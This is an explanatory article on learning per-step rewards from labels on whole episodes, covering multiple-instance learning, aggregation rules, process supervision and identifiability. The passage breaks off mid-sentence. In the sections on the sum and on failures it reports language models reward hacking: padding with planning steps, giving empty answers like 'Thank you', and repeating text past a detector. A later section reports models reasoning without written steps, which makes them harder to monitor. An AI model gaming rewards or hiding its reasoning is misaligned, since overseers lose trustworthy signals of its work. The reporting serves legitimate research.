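# Recovering Step Rewards from Labels on Whole Episodes: A Multiple-Instance Learning Account

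## What does it mean to recover step rewards from labels on whole episodes?

In reinforcement learning, a branch of machine learning, a program learns to act by trial and error. The program, or the robot it controls, is called the *agent*. At each moment the agent observes a *state* (for a robot, the readings of its cameras and joints), takes an *action*, and arrives in a new state. Its *policy* is the rule that picks an action in each state. An *episode*, or trajectory, is one complete run of H *steps*, where H is the *horizon* and each step consists of a state and the action the agent took there. In the standard model, every step has a numerical value called the *step reward*, and the *return* of an episode is the sum of its step rewards. The goal is to find a policy whose episodes have a high average return.

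The standard model takes step rewards as given. In a video game, the score provides them. A robot folding laundry has no such source of rewards, so developers collect people's judgements of its behaviour and use them to fit a *reward model*, a function that estimates the reward for any step. Often each judgement covers a whole episode, as a score, a pass or fail, or a preference for one episode over another. The learner then has to infer the reward for each step, which nobody has recorded, from these *episode labels*.

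### Why people label whole episodes

People usually label whole episodes because labelling every step takes too much time and effort. Efroni, Merlis and Mannor (2020), in *Reinforcement Learning with Trajectory Feedback*, consider a self-driving car that needs a person to score every state and action. The labeller might refuse because of the "Sisyphean nature of this task", or might take too long to be useful. In their other example, users who must rate every part of a multi-stage interface may lose patience and grow more negative about the whole, which would change what the labels measure.

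Single steps can also be hard to judge. Chatterji, Pacchiano and colleagues (2021) note in *On the Theory of Reinforcement Learning with Once-per-Episode Feedback* that it is easy to check whether a robot has folded a pile of clothes, but unclear what reward each movement should get. *Reinforcement Learning with Segment Feedback* (2025) gives the example of a robot scrambling eggs. In written mathematical reasoning, the steps after a mistake inherit it, and Jia, Fang and colleagues (2026) conclude in *The Weakest Link Tells It All* that the correctness of a later step taken alone is ill-defined. They instead judge *prefixes*, meaning everything from the question up to a given step.

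Roboticists now collect episode labels on a large scale. In *Learning from Fleet Experience*, Chao Yu and colleagues (2026) trained shared policies on fleets of up to 96 robots. Human operators reset the scene and marked each episode as a success or a failure. The researchers found that a failure label "does not precisely locate the onset of failure", so they guessed where the trouble lay, using the same rule for every failure. They took up to three seconds of the failed episode, ending about a third of a second before the recorded end, and searched the successful episodes for similar moments to imitate.

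*RL Token* (2026) describes a simpler approach. A human supervisor labels the end of each robot episode, and the learning algorithm receives a reward of 1 at the last step after a success and 0 otherwise. These step rewards add up to the label, as the standard model requires, but they contain no information about which earlier movement determined the outcome.

### Bags and instances

Chemists had faced the same problem years earlier. A drug molecule works by fitting into a cavity in a larger molecule, and it can take many shapes by rotating its bonds. A laboratory test can show that the molecule binds without showing which shape it binds in. Dietterich, Lathrop and Lozano-Pérez (1997), in *Solving the multiple instance problem with axis-parallel rectangles*, compared this to the problem of a locksmith who has to infer what kind of key opens a supply-room door. The staff hand over their key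 chains, each of which holds a key that fits, but nobody will point out which key it is, and the locksmith has no access to the door.

They named this the multiple instance problem, and the field that grew from it is *multiple-instance learning*. In its vocabulary the molecule is a *bag*, each of its shapes is an *instance*, and the learner sees a label for the bag only. Dietterich and colleagues wrote the link between the two levels as

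$$f(m) = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if } g(x_j) = 1 \text{ for at least one shape } x_j \text{ of } m, \\ 0 & \text{otherwise,} \end{cases}$$

where f is the observed result for molecule m and g is the hidden result for a single shape. This is the *standard multiple-instance assumption*: a bag is positive exactly when at least one of its instances is positive. Under it the two labels carry very different amounts of information. A negative label settles the status of every instance in the bag, whereas a positive label leaves open which instance was responsible, and how many were.

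The test case was musk, a class of perfume compounds that human experts identify by smell. One data set held 92 molecules with 476 shapes between them, and the other held 102 molecules with 6,598 shapes. The best algorithm looked for a range of permitted values on each relevant measurement of a molecule's surface, such that at least one shape of every musk fell within all the ranges and no shape of any non-musk did. It classified 92.4% of molecules correctly on the smaller set and 89.2% on the larger. A standard neural network that ignored the bag structure classified 75.0% and 67.7% correctly. Part of that gap arose because the network also lacked the built-in assumption that a good rule takes the form of ranges, so range-based methods that ignored the bags are a fairer comparison. The best of these came close on the smaller set (90.2%) but fell well behind on the larger (75.5%), where molecules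 had about 65 shapes on average.

Multiple-instance learning has had two goals from the start, labelling single instances and labelling whole bags. Dietterich and colleagues said they wanted to approximate g, the function for single shapes, which a chemist needs to design a better drug. But they reported accuracy on whole molecules, because nobody knew which shape of a musk molecule was active. Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2008), in *Multi-Instance Multi-Label Learning*, describe the purpose of the field as labelling unseen bags correctly.

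Carbonneau, Cheplygina and colleagues (2016), in *Multiple Instance Learning*, a survey of the field, report that the best classifier of bags is rarely the best classifier of instances. This is because errors on instances affect the bag's label differently in positive and negative bags. Once the classifier has found one positive instance in a positive bag, its errors on the others don't change the bag's label, but a single false positive in a negative bag makes the label wrong. If every negative bag holds a hundred instances and the classifier errs on one in each, it gets 99% of the negative instances right and every negative bag wrong. A classifier can also label every bag correctly while making many errors on the instances inside positive bags.

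### Episodes as bags

Early, Bewley and colleagues (2022) showed in *Non-Markovian Reward Modelling from Trajectory Labels via Interpretable Multiple Instance Learning* that learning rewards from episode labels has the same structure as multiple-instance learning.

| Multiple-instance learning | Musk problem | Reward learning |
|---|---|---|
| Bag | Molecule | Episode |
| Instance | One shape of the molecule | One step (state and action) |
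| Bag label, observed | Musk or not | Episode label |
| Instance label, hidden | Whether this shape is active | Step reward |

Treating episodes as bags requires a broader definition of multiple-instance learning than the one from 1997. A return is a number to which every step may contribute, whereas a musk label is a yes or no that one shape can decide. Researchers had already extended multiple-instance learning to other kinds of labels, and *In-Context Multiple Instance Learning* (2026) allows the bag label to be a class, a real value or the time until an event. Steps are also ordered and depend on one another, while the original formulation treats a bag as an unordered set of independent instances. Early and colleagues therefore let a step's reward also depend on a memory of earlier steps. Without that memory, their problem reduces to the plain sum.

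With N labelled episodes, where episode i has label $Y_i$ and steps $(s_{i,1}, a_{i,1}), \dots, (s_{i,H}, a_{i,H})$, the fitting problem is to choose the reward function r that minimises the squared gap between predicted and observed totals:

$$\hat r = \arg\min_{r} \sum_{i=1}^{N} \Big( Y_i - \sum_{h=1}^{H} r(s_{i,h}, a_{i,h}) \Big)^2 .$$

The data contains labels for whole episodes but no rewards for individual steps. The learner predicts a reward for each step, adds up the predictions within each episode, and adjusts them until the sums match the labels.

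When there are few distinct states and actions, this is ordinary linear regression, as Efroni and colleagues point out. An episode's label is the sum of the number of times each state-action pair occurs, multiplied by that pair's unknown reward, plus noise. For example, suppose an agent has only two kinds of step, A and B, and an episode with two A's and one B gets a score of 5. The rewards for A and B could be 2 and 1, but they could also be 1 and 3, or 0 and 5. In general, a single total doesn't determine the step rewards. If a second episode, with one A and two B's, gets a score of 4, then A must be worth 2 and B must be worth 1. The second episode settles the rewards because it mixes the steps in a different proportion. For camera images or text, the table of counts would be impossibly large, so a neural network represents r instead, but the quantity to minimise is the same.

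### Three aims

Solving the fitting problem can serve three goals. The first is to predict the labels of new episodes, for instance to rank an agent's runs without asking a person again. Success means a small error on labelled episodes held out from training. The second is to recover the reward of each step, in order to find where an episode went wrong. Success means agreement with the true step rewards, if they are known. The third is to train a good policy, which is judged by the return it earns.

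Accurate label predictions do not guarantee correct step rewards, because when steps always occur together, their combined value can be divided among them in any way without changing the predicted labels. A new policy may also favour steps that were rare in the labelled episodes. Errors in the rewards for those steps had little effect on the fit, but would now affect the policy's behaviour.

In *Do We Need to Verify Step by Step?*, Jia, Rakhlin and Xie (2025) state the second difficulty formally. Let J(π) be the expected return of policy π under the true rewards and $J_{\hat r}(\pi)$ its expected return under the learned ones. Least squares makes the error in total reward small on episodes from the policy that collected the data. But training depends on the size of $|J(\pi) - J_{\hat r}(\pi)|$ for some other policy π. Whether the error on the collected episodes bounds this difference depends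 on how well the data cover the steps that π takes.

A policy can also improve without step rewards. Chatterji and colleagues proved, without assuming that step rewards exist, that an agent can learn to succeed from one binary label per episode. In their model, the probability of success depends on features of the whole episode. In practice, learning with the fleet of 96 robots raised the success rate on a phone-packaging task from 79.2% to 98.3%, starting from a policy that human experts had already helped to train. Yu and colleagues never estimated what each movement was worth. A well-trained policy is therefore weak evidence that a method has found the right step rewards.

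### Outcome supervision and process supervision

When a language model solves a mathematics problem, it writes out a chain of steps and then an answer, and the chain is the episode. Language model researchers call training from one label per episode *outcome supervision* and training from a label on every step *process supervision*. In the notation of Jia, Rakhlin and Xie, an outcome-supervised record is $(s_1, a_1, \dots, s_H, a_H, R)$, with a single total reward R at the end, while a process-supervised record has a reward after each action.

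A *process reward model* scores each step of a piece of reasoning, while an *outcome reward model* scores the finished solution. In *Let's Verify Step by Step*, Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues (2023) trained a process reward model for OpenAI on about 800,000 human labels, each marking a step as positive, negative or neutral, across 75,000 solutions. Few groups can pay for such data, which Jia, Fang and colleagues call "prohibitively expensive".

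The type of model and the type of supervision are separate choices, so one can train a process reward model from outcome labels alone. This is the reasoning version of recovering step rewards from episode labels. In reasoning, the hidden step reward is usually a verdict, correct or incorrect, rather than a share of a total score as it is for the laundry robot. Jia, Fang and colleagues attach the verdict to prefixes and call a prefix "positive" if it contains an error.

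### People, answer checkers and oracles

Episode labels come from people, from machines that check answers, and from simulations, and results from one source do not automatically hold for another.

Human labels motivate the whole problem. People judged which compounds were musky, and their judgements varied a good deal between publications. Dietterich and colleagues kept only compounds that appeared in at least two publications and on which all the publications agreed, which removed the hard cases. The operators of the robot fleet are a present-day example of human labellers.

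Most work on reasoning uses machine-checked labels. A program compares the final answer with the known one and returns correct or incorrect, which takes very little compute. Lightman and colleagues warn that this check also marks solutions as correct when they reach the right answer through wrong reasoning. These errors bias recovered step labels rather than just adding random noise, because the label then counts as evidence that false steps are correct.

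Simulated labels come from an *oracle*, a reward function that the experimenters wrote themselves. The program computes the true reward of each step, adds the rewards up, and shows the learner only the total. Early and colleagues used simulated labels. Because the experimenters know the step rewards, they can measure directly how well a method recovers them, which human episode labels alone never allow. Dietterich and colleagues had likewise built an artificial data set so that they would know the right answer.

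Most experiments on recovering step rewards use machine-checked or simulated labels. Early and colleagues list three ways in which their oracle differs from a person. It gives exact numerical returns, whereas people find it easier to compare episodes or call them good or bad. It labels every episode, whereas people have limited time. It also makes no mistakes. They imitated human error by randomly swapping labels between episodes, but people's errors may not be random. Psychologists have found that people who rate an experience afterwards give extra weight to its most intense moment and its end. A labeller who did this would mislead the learner about the same kinds of step every time.

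## How do the steps of an episode combine into one label?

The fitting problem above adds up the predicted step rewards and compares the total with the label. Adding them up is an assumption. To work back from a single label to the steps, a learner has to suppose some *aggregation rule*, a function that turns step rewards into the label. Ren and Xie (2026), in *When Does Trajectory-Level Supervision Permit Efficient Offline Reinforcement Learning?*, write the general case as

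$$R(\tau) = \sigma\big(r_1(s_1,a_1), \dots, r_H(s_H,a_H)\big),$$

where τ is the episode, $r_h$ is the reward of step h and σ is the aggregation rule. In their analysis the learner knows σ and has to find only the rewards. In practice a developer has to choose σ, and the choice affects which steps get the blame. A low score could mean that the steps were mediocre on average, or that one of them was a disaster.

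### Five rules

Under the *sum*, $R = \sum_h r_h$, a good step can make up for a bad one, and raising any step's reward by one unit raises the label by one unit, whatever the other steps were. Jia, Fang and colleagues object that every step then receives equal credit, regardless of which one was responsible. This is true of a single update, because least squares pushes every prediction within an episode equally hard in the same direction. But the learned rewards can still differ, because steps occur in different mixtures across episodes, like A and B in the earlier example.

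The *mean*, $R = \frac{1}{H}\sum_h r_h$, is the proportion of correct steps when each step is either right or wrong. The mean and the sum rank episodes of equal length identically. When lengths vary, ten additional adequate steps raise the sum but may leave the mean unchanged. A single mistake lowers the mean by $1/H$, which is a smaller drop in a longer episode.

The standard multiple-instance assumption is a maximum, $R = \max_h r_h$, where each $r_h$ is 0 or 1. When 1 means "contains an error", this is the weakest-link rule. When steps have quality scores instead of error flags, the same rule becomes a minimum, $R = \min_h r_h$. The worst step alone determines the label, so all the blame is assigned to it.

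Under the *product*, $R = \prod_h r_h$, all steps must succeed. If each reward is 0 or 1, the product and the minimum are the same function, but they differ for values in between. If $r_h$ is the probability that step $h$ is correct and errors are independent, the product is the probability that the whole episode is correct. Many slightly doubtful steps can make it small even though none of them is bad. The benefit of improving one step also depends on the other steps. If two steps have reward 0, fixing only one leaves the label at 0.

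Finally, Early and colleagues represent the memory that they add to the sum as a *hidden state* h:

$$R(\tau) = \sum_{t} r(s_t, a_t, h_{t+1}), \qquad h_{t+1} = \delta(h_t, s_t, a_t),$$

where δ updates the hidden state at each step. In one of their simulated tasks, an agent earns reward in a treasure zone only if it has already visited another zone to collect a key. Collecting the key earns nothing in itself. The true step rewards therefore all fall on the treasure steps, although a person explaining a failed episode would point to the missing key. Even perfect recovery of step rewards would not explain that failure without the hidden state.

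This last rule is general enough to include the others. For instance, suppose the hidden state stores the worst error so far, and each step's reward is the amount by which the step increases that value. The rewards then add up to the maximum, and if errors are all-or-nothing, the first error accounts for the whole total. Because the rule is so general, the learner has to infer δ as well as the rewards.

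To compare the rules, suppose a robot folds a shirt in five steps, with quality scores of 0.9, 0.8, 0.2, 0.9 and 0.7. For the hidden-state rule, suppose the labeller loses confidence at the first score below 0.5 and halves that score and all later ones.

| Rule | Label | Label if the third step had scored 0.8 | Label if the last step had scored 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sum | 3.5 | 4.1 | 3.7 |
| Mean | 0.70 | 0.82 | 0.74 |
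| Minimum (weakest link) | 0.2 | 0.7 | 0.2 |
| Product | 0.09 | 0.36 | 0.12 |
| Sum with hidden state | 2.6 | 4.1 | 2.7 |

Under the minimum, a better last step does not change the label. Under the hidden-state rule, raising the third step's score by 0.6 raises the label by 1.5, because the mistake there also halved the value of every later step. A learner that wrongly treated the label 0.2 as a mean would infer that the steps averaged 0.2, when four of the five scored 0.7 or better.

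### Mostly correct steps, incorrect episodes

The choice between sum and product matters most in long episodes. Emadi (2026), in *The Critical Horizon*, considers an agent that gets each of 100 steps right independently with probability 0.99. On average, 99 steps are correct, but the probability that all 100 are correct is $0.99^{100} \approx 0.37$, so nearly two in three episodes contain an error. Emadi concludes that systems trained on the sum learn to produce sequences that are mostly correct but invalid.

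The example doesn't quite establish this, because greater accuracy per step raises both quantities. The two can conflict when agents distribute their errors differently. Suppose a steady agent makes one mistake in every 100-step episode, while an erratic agent makes none in half of its episodes and ten in the other half. The steady agent has the higher average sum, with 99 correct steps per episode against 95, but the erratic agent has the higher average product, because it completes half of its episodes without error and the steady agent completes none.

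But training directly on the product is difficult. If each of H steps has accuracy p, the sum Hp changes with p at the rate H, while the product $p^H$ changes at the rate $Hp^{H-1}$. For 100 steps at 95% accuracy, the factor $0.95^{99}$ is about 0.006, so small improvements in accuracy barely change the product. Emadi proposes starting with the sum and shifting weight towards the product as the agent improves.

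Cheng, Qiao and colleagues (2025), in *Stop Summation*, argue for abandoning the sum altogether. They started from step scores, which they obtained by training a process reward model on the human step labels of Lightman and colleagues. Their question was how to combine those scores when training a language model by reinforcement learning. The usual method credits a step with the sum of its own score and all later ones. They used the lowest score instead:

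$$G_t = \begin{cases} \min(r_t, \dots, r_n) & \text{if } t \le w, \\ 0 & \text{if } t > w, \end{cases}$$

where w is the worst of the n steps. Every step up to the worst one receives its low score, because those steps led the model there. Later steps receive nothing.

Their main argument for the minimum is that a model can learn to exploit a sum. In one example from training, a solution opened with three steps of planning, which scored well, followed by six steps of calculation, some of them wrong. Summed credit made the planning steps more likely and the wrong steps less likely, so the model could raise its total by planning and never solving the problem. With the minimum, all nine steps became less likely, especially the first wrong one. A sum can also keep growing as steps are added, while a minimum stays within the range of a single score.

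They tested this on Qwen2.5-Math-7B, an open model that averaged 39.5% on five mathematics benchmarks before training. With summed credit, training collapsed at step 25, and the average had dropped to about 30% by step 80. With the minimum, training remained stable for more than 200 steps and the average reached 49.3%. It reached 53.3% when the researchers also checked final answers on a tenth of the problems. Answer checks alone gave 48.3% and took about three times as many training steps to reach the same accuracy.

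This is good evidence against summing the scores of a learned reward model. It is weaker evidence for the minimum in particular, because a mean or a product would also have kept the values within a fixed range, and the main comparison was only with the sum. Even with the minimum, the model began to exploit the scores at step 270 when trained without answer checks. It gave empty or irrelevant answers, such as "Thank you", that the reward model scored highly.

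Emadi's analysis assumes true step labels, while Cheng and colleagues used a model's estimates, which a language model can learn to raise without improving its reasoning. This difference could explain why Emadi's advice to begin with the sum seems to contradict these results.

### How people judge a sequence

The task suggests an aggregation rule when a program checks the answers. But when people give the labels, the rule depends on how they form an overall judgement. Psychologists have studied this mostly by asking people about their own experiences.

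People's tendency to give extra weight to an experience's most intense moment and its end is called the *peak-end rule*. *Prolonging Medical Procedures to Exploit the Peak‐End Rule* describes an early experiment by Daniel Kahneman and colleagues. Subjects held a hand in water at 14°C for 60 seconds. Later they repeated this but kept the hand in for another 30 seconds while the water warmed to 15°C, which most still found painful, though less so. When asked which trial they would rather repeat, most chose the longer one, even though its total discomfort was greater because it included all the pain of the shorter trial and more.

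Other experiments compared ratings during an experience with a rating afterwards. *From Experience to Memory* describes a 1993 study in which people used a slider to report their feelings throughout short, plotless film clips. The most extreme moment and the final moments best predicted how they later rated the whole clip. *Mental effort and discomfort* reports that the average, peak and end each helped to predict people's overall ratings after a demanding mental task, but the total did not. On this evidence, the sum that most work on reward learning assumes is a poor model of how people rate experiences.

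A labeller who averaged the worst and last steps would give the shirt-folding episode (0.2 + 0.7)/2 = 0.45. If the last step improved from 0.7 to 0.9, the label would rise by 0.1. A learner that assumed the label was the mean of five steps would infer that the last step had improved by 0.5.

The peak-end rule doesn't always hold. *End-of-visit experience and patient trust in traditional Chinese medicine outpatient care* summarises evidence that peaks and ends predict ratings given soon after an experience, but that this relationship weakens somewhere between three and seven weeks later. Over longer intervals, people rely more on general knowledge about the event than on memory of its details. The paper also cites research in three national samples, where average feeling, weighted by duration, best predicted how people rated an ordinary day, and people largely ignored how the day ended. A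 person scoring robot videos does so straight away, which favours the peak-end rule, but probably has no strong feelings about them, which favours the mean.

Studies of people judging agents are closer to this problem, but harder to interpret. *Pref-GUIDE* (2025) collected feedback from 50 people as they watched agents act. Nearly identical stretches of behaviour at different times in the same episode received very different feedback. In *Reward Learning through Ranking Mean Squared Error* (2026), eight participants often gave different ratings to stretches of behaviour with similar returns. A hidden state in the labeller's mind could explain both results, but so could inconsistency. The participants in the ratings study may also have valued something that the programmed reward didn't include.

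Wang and Fitzgerald (2026), in *Learning from Human Corrections through Temporal Preferences*, found clearer evidence that order matters. They analysed 876 corrections by 120 people who could interrupt a robot arm they were supervising. One model assumed that the robot's behaviour seemed steadily worse until the person stepped in. Another, inspired by the peak-end rule, assumed that it first improved to a peak and then declined. The steady-decline model predicted the time left until the interruption with an average error of 0.94 seconds, compared with 1.11 seconds for the peak model. Shuffling the order of the estimated values made both models' predictions worse, which would not happen if only their total mattered. However, people may use a different rule to decide when to interrupt than to score a whole episode.

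### Regret instead of reward

People may also be judging something other than reward. Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2022), in *Models of human preference for learning reward functions*, propose that preferences follow *regret*, the amount by which a stretch of behaviour falls short of the best possible decisions. When actions have predictable results, the regret of a stretch that starts in state $s_0$ and ends in state $s_k$ is

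$$\text{regret} = V^*(s_0) - \Big(\sum_{t=0}^{k-1} r_t + V^*(s_k)\Big),$$

where $V^*(s)$ is the return of an optimal policy from state s onwards. Their example compares a car speeding towards a wall, which it has not yet hit, with a car that escapes a crash with a scrape. The scrape costs some reward, so the doomed car has the higher sum. The car that escapes has the lower regret, and most people would presumably prefer it.

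To test the idea, they taught people a delivery game on a 10-by-10 grid, with rewards expressed as dollars, and asked them to choose between short paths. After removing subjects who had misunderstood the task or weren't paying attention, they had 1,812 preferences from 50 people. They scored each model by its cross-entropy loss, which is lower when the model gives a higher probability to the choices people made. The loss was 0.69 for guessing, 0.62 for the summed-reward model and 0.57 for the regret model. Regret predicted better, though both models left much of people's behaviour unexplained.

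For whole episodes, the two models often agree. If two episodes start in the same state, run to the end and involve no chance, their regrets differ by the same amount as their returns, so both models predict the same preference. The models disagree when one episode had a harder start, or when luck matters, as when someone buys a lottery ticket and wins.

Regret is also a sum over steps, but each term measures how much the chosen action reduced the best achievable return. If an agent turns towards a wall and inevitably crashes, the blame falls on the turn rather than the crash. *Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking it for Reward* (2023) examines what happens when a learner assumes that people's preferences follow summed reward but they follow regret. The learner then recovers a measure of how good each decision was and treats it as the reward.

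People's judgements also depend on the question they are asked. Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues (2025), in *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*, used a similar delivery game, with nine subjects in each group. Replacing "Which path do you prefer?" with "Which path has better immediate outcomes?" moved preferences slightly but significantly towards summed reward. Asking which path reflected better decision-making did not significantly move preferences towards regret.

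People taught to calculate summed reward or regret shifted their preferences toward the model they had learned, as long as they stayed in the same game. When they moved to a different game, only the summed-reward training still had a significant effect. But untrained subjects in that game matched the regret model more closely than trained subjects matched summed reward. Each group had only ten subjects, but the results suggest that developers can partly choose an aggregation rule by how they instruct labellers.

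### Where the rules fail

Every rule assumes a fixed relation between the recorded steps and the label, and real episodes break it in several ways.

An episode that reaches the right answer through wrong reasoning still passes, and the effect of this false pass depends on the rule that combines the steps. Under the weakest-link rule or the product, a pass implies that every step was correct, so a single false pass labels a bad step as correct. Under a sum, it slightly raises the estimate for every step in the episode.

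In one run by Cheng and colleagues, false passes caused training to collapse within five updates. The answer-checking program began to accept long, highly repetitive solutions as correct, and the model quickly learned to repeat itself. Treating the repetitive solutions as failures helped little, because the model learned to repeat itself in ways that the repetition detector missed.

Later steps can also repair earlier errors. A language model may go back and correct a slip in its algebra, then finish correctly. Under the weakest-link rule, any continuation of a faulty prefix counts as faulty, so a learner using that rule has to treat the slip as correct to explain the passing label. Jia, Fang and colleagues develop their method for reasoning without self-correction, and say that a simple conceptual change extends it to backtracking.

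A sum can represent a repair as a loss followed by a gain. If the robot drops the shirt and picks it up again, the two steps may cancel out. But the sum cannot represent that picking up the shirt was valuable only because the robot had dropped it, unless the recorded state shows the shirt on the floor. A hidden state can record that an error has not been fixed, and a later step can clear that record.

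The label may also depend on something missing from the record. In another of the simulated tasks from Early and colleagues, the agent loses a point for each step it spends in the treasure zone during the first 50 steps, and gains a point for each step it spends there afterwards. The recorded state contains the agent's position but not the time. The same position is therefore sometimes good and sometimes bad, and a learner that looks at each step separately can only average the two.

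Language models have begun to create this problem in reasoning, where the written steps were supposed to record the reasoning. The UK AI Security Institute tests new models before release, and its *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) warns that several properties that make models monitorable are weakening. One test measured how hard a mathematics problem a model can solve without writing out any steps. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes, while earlier models had managed problems that would take at most about 6 minutes, according to a Chinese news report, 凤凰网科技's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026).

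The trend will probably continue, since *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (Pachocki et al., 2026) found that models get better at reasoning without written steps as they get better at predicting text.

AISI's test shows what models can do without written steps, but not how often they leave the decisive reasoning out of an ordinary solution. When they do leave it out, every aggregation rule can attribute the label only to the written steps. If the unwritten reasoning was wrong, the first written step that shows the result of the mistake is blamed. If the unwritten reasoning was right but the written steps were wrong, the solution passes and those steps count as correct.

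## When do episode labels determine the reward of each step?

Two different sets of step rewards may predict every label equally well, even with the right aggregation rule and unlimited, error-free labels. Step rewards are *identifiable* when only one set fits the labels. Identifiability depends on which episodes the agent produced, and collecting more episodes of the same kinds doesn't help.

### Counting steps

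The sum is the simplest rule to analyse. Suppose there are d types of step. The *count vector* $c_i$ of episode i lists how often each type occurs in it, and r lists the unknown rewards, so the label is $Y_i = c_i \cdot r$. If some other rewards r′ also fit every label, the difference δ = r′ − r satisfies

$$c_i \cdot \delta = 0 \quad \text{for every episode } i.$$

A nonzero δ with this property exists unless the count vectors span the d-dimensional space, meaning that weighted sums of them can produce any list of d numbers. The step rewards are therefore identifiable exactly when the count vectors span the space, which requires at least d episodes with different mixtures of steps.

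In one example, a kitchen robot's episodes have four steps each. Its true rewards are +2 for fetching an item, −3 for a spill, +1 for wiping and 0 for idling. At first the learner has only episodes 1 to 3.

| Episode | Fetch | Spill | Wipe | Idle | Label |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 3 | 2 |
| 2 | 2 | 0 | 0 | 2 | 4 |
| 3 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 4 (added later) | 1 | 1 | 0 | 2 | −1 |

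Episodes 1 and 2 give two equations for fetching and idling, and the only solution is 2 for fetching and 0 for idling. Episode 3 then shows that a spill and a wipe are worth −2 together, but not how to divide that between them. The true values of −3 for the spill and 1 for the wipe fit, but so do −1 and −1, or 1 and −3. The last pair would reward the spill and penalize the wipe.

A learning algorithm will pick one of these solutions anyway. Gradient descent on the table of rewards, starting from zero, finds the smallest-norm solution, the one with the smallest sum of squared rewards. This solution gives the spill and the wipe −1 each. A robot trained on these rewards would avoid wiping, because idling gets 0. It would also accept a spill in exchange for one more fetch, because the learned rewards add up to 2 − 1 = 1, although the true total is 2 − 3 = −1.

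Testing the fitted rewards on new episodes might not expose the error. If the robot that produced the data always wipes up its spills, every new episode contains as many wipes as spills, and the wrong rewards predict its label perfectly. In general, the labels determine a policy's return if and only if its average count vector is a weighted sum of the observed count vectors.

Episode 4, in which the robot leaves a spill on the floor, determines both rewards. Its label of −1 implies that a spill is worth −3, so a wipe must be worth +1. Repeating episode 3 any number of times would add no information.

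*TrajEvolve* (2026) describes a way to create informative episodes on purpose. In ALFWorld, a simulation of household tasks, the method removes one step from a successful episode and replays the remaining actions. If the task now fails, the step was necessary; otherwise, it was redundant. In one successful episode, four actions that the agent had executed without error turned out to be redundant, which the final success alone could not have shown. For the kitchen robot, removing the wipe from episode 3 would leave a fetch, a spill and an idle step, and the label of −1 would again settle the question. But replaying requires an environment that the researchers can reset, and the method can't test the steps of failed episodes.

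The same condition applies when a reward model uses features instead of step types. If the reward is a weighted sum of features, such as gripper speed and cup tilt, the learner adds up each feature over each episode. The resulting vectors of totals must span the space of possible weights.

### Reward that moves along an episode

In the kitchen example, a fetch is worth the same whenever it happens. If rewards may depend on time, a fetch at step 1 and a fetch at step 2 are different types of step. Every episode has exactly one first step and one second step, so adding 5 to all first-step rewards and subtracting 5 from all second-step rewards leaves every return the same. No collection of complete episodes can therefore distinguish the shifted rewards from the originals. With H steps per episode, there are H − 1 independent shifts of this kind.

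Assuming that rewards don't depend on time often removes this freedom, but not when the environment forces steps into a fixed pattern. Suppose a robot has to alternate between picking things up and putting them down, and always finishes with its hands empty. Every episode contains equal numbers of both steps, so the labels determine only the combined reward of one pick-up and one put-down.

Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021), in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, found the same problem in *inverse reinforcement learning*, where a learner infers rewards from an agent's behaviour instead of from labels. If an environment cycles through groups of states in a fixed order, one can raise all the rewards in one group and lower those in the next without affecting what the agent does.

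They also showed that letting the agent stay in its starting state for a step can solve the problem. Suppose it can do so, actions have predictable results, and it can reach every other state within m steps. Then its policy over any horizon of at least m + 1 steps determines the rewards up to a constant, as long as the rewards don't depend on time and the learner knows any reward for the final state. The proof uses a condition closely related to the count-vector condition. By waiting or not waiting, the agent can produce paths whose counts of visits to each state span the space.

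*Potential shaping* is a more general way to move reward along an episode. It gives each state s a number Φ(s), called its potential, and changes the reward for moving from s to s′ to

$$r'(s,a,s') = r(s,a,s') + \Phi(s') - \Phi(s).$$

The agent's reward increases by a state's potential when it enters the state and decreases by the same amount when it leaves. Over a whole episode, the potentials of the states in between cancel, so the return changes only by the potential of the last state minus that of the first. If both are zero, the return stays the same. Shifting reward between time steps is the special case in which the potential depends only on the time.

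The robot's smallest-norm rewards are also an example of potential shaping, in which a wet floor has a potential of 2 and a dry floor has a potential of 0. A spill makes a dry floor wet, so its reward rises from −3 to −1. A wipe makes the floor dry again, so its reward falls from 1 to −1. Episodes 1 to 3 start and end with a dry floor, so their returns stay the same. Episode 4 ends with a wet floor, and its shaped return of 1 exceeds its true label by 2.

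Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022), in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, proved that knowing the exact return of every possible episode determines the reward of each step that an episode can contain, up to shaping. Their argument compares two reward functions that give every episode the same return. Any two continuations from a reachable state can follow the same beginning, so the two functions must disagree about the return of both continuations by the same amount. This amount depends only on the state, and it is the potential.

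They analysed infinite episodes with discounted rewards, where discounting shrinks the potential's contribution towards zero over time. In finite episodes, the potential must be zero at the end.

Randomness in the environment can reduce the ambiguity. If a reward may depend only on the state and action, and the next state is random, the reward cannot include a term for the particular state that follows. This rules out many potentials. Skalse and colleagues point out that in a deterministic environment every potential remains possible, because the state and action determine the next state.

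Restricting the reward further to depend only on the state also helps. *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* (2026) shows that such rewards can be learned from behaviour, up to a constant, if and only if constant potentials are the only ones that, in every state, change the rewards of all actions by the same amount.

Written reasoning is an especially difficult case because it is deterministic. Adding a step to a solution always produces the same longer text, and only one path leads to any given text. With two options at each of two steps, there are four complete solutions but six step rewards, so the labels leave two degrees of freedom in the rewards. If each label is the sum of the step rewards, a model that could score every step in every context separately could not recover those rewards from outcome labels. In practice, the scores it learns depend on how strongly it tends to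 give similar scores to similar steps in different solutions, and that tendency comes from its design and earlier training, not from the labels.

### Labels that only compare episodes

When people say which of two episodes they prefer, the learner gets information about the difference between the two returns. If every episode has four steps, the entries of the difference between any two count vectors sum to zero, so these differences cannot span the whole space, however many pairs people compare. The missing direction is a constant shift in the step rewards. Adding k to every step reward adds 4k to every return and leaves every comparison the same.

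Ren and Xie note that uniform shifts in return do not affect which policy is best, which is true as long as every episode has the same length. Suppose the kitchen robot can stop early. If each learned reward is 3 too low, fetching appears to have a reward of −1 and the robot stops as soon as it can. If each is 1 too high and the robot can prolong an episode, it gains by idling. Comparing episodes of different lengths would determine the constant.

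Surprisingly, comparisons determine more when people sometimes make mistakes. The usual model of preferences assumes that

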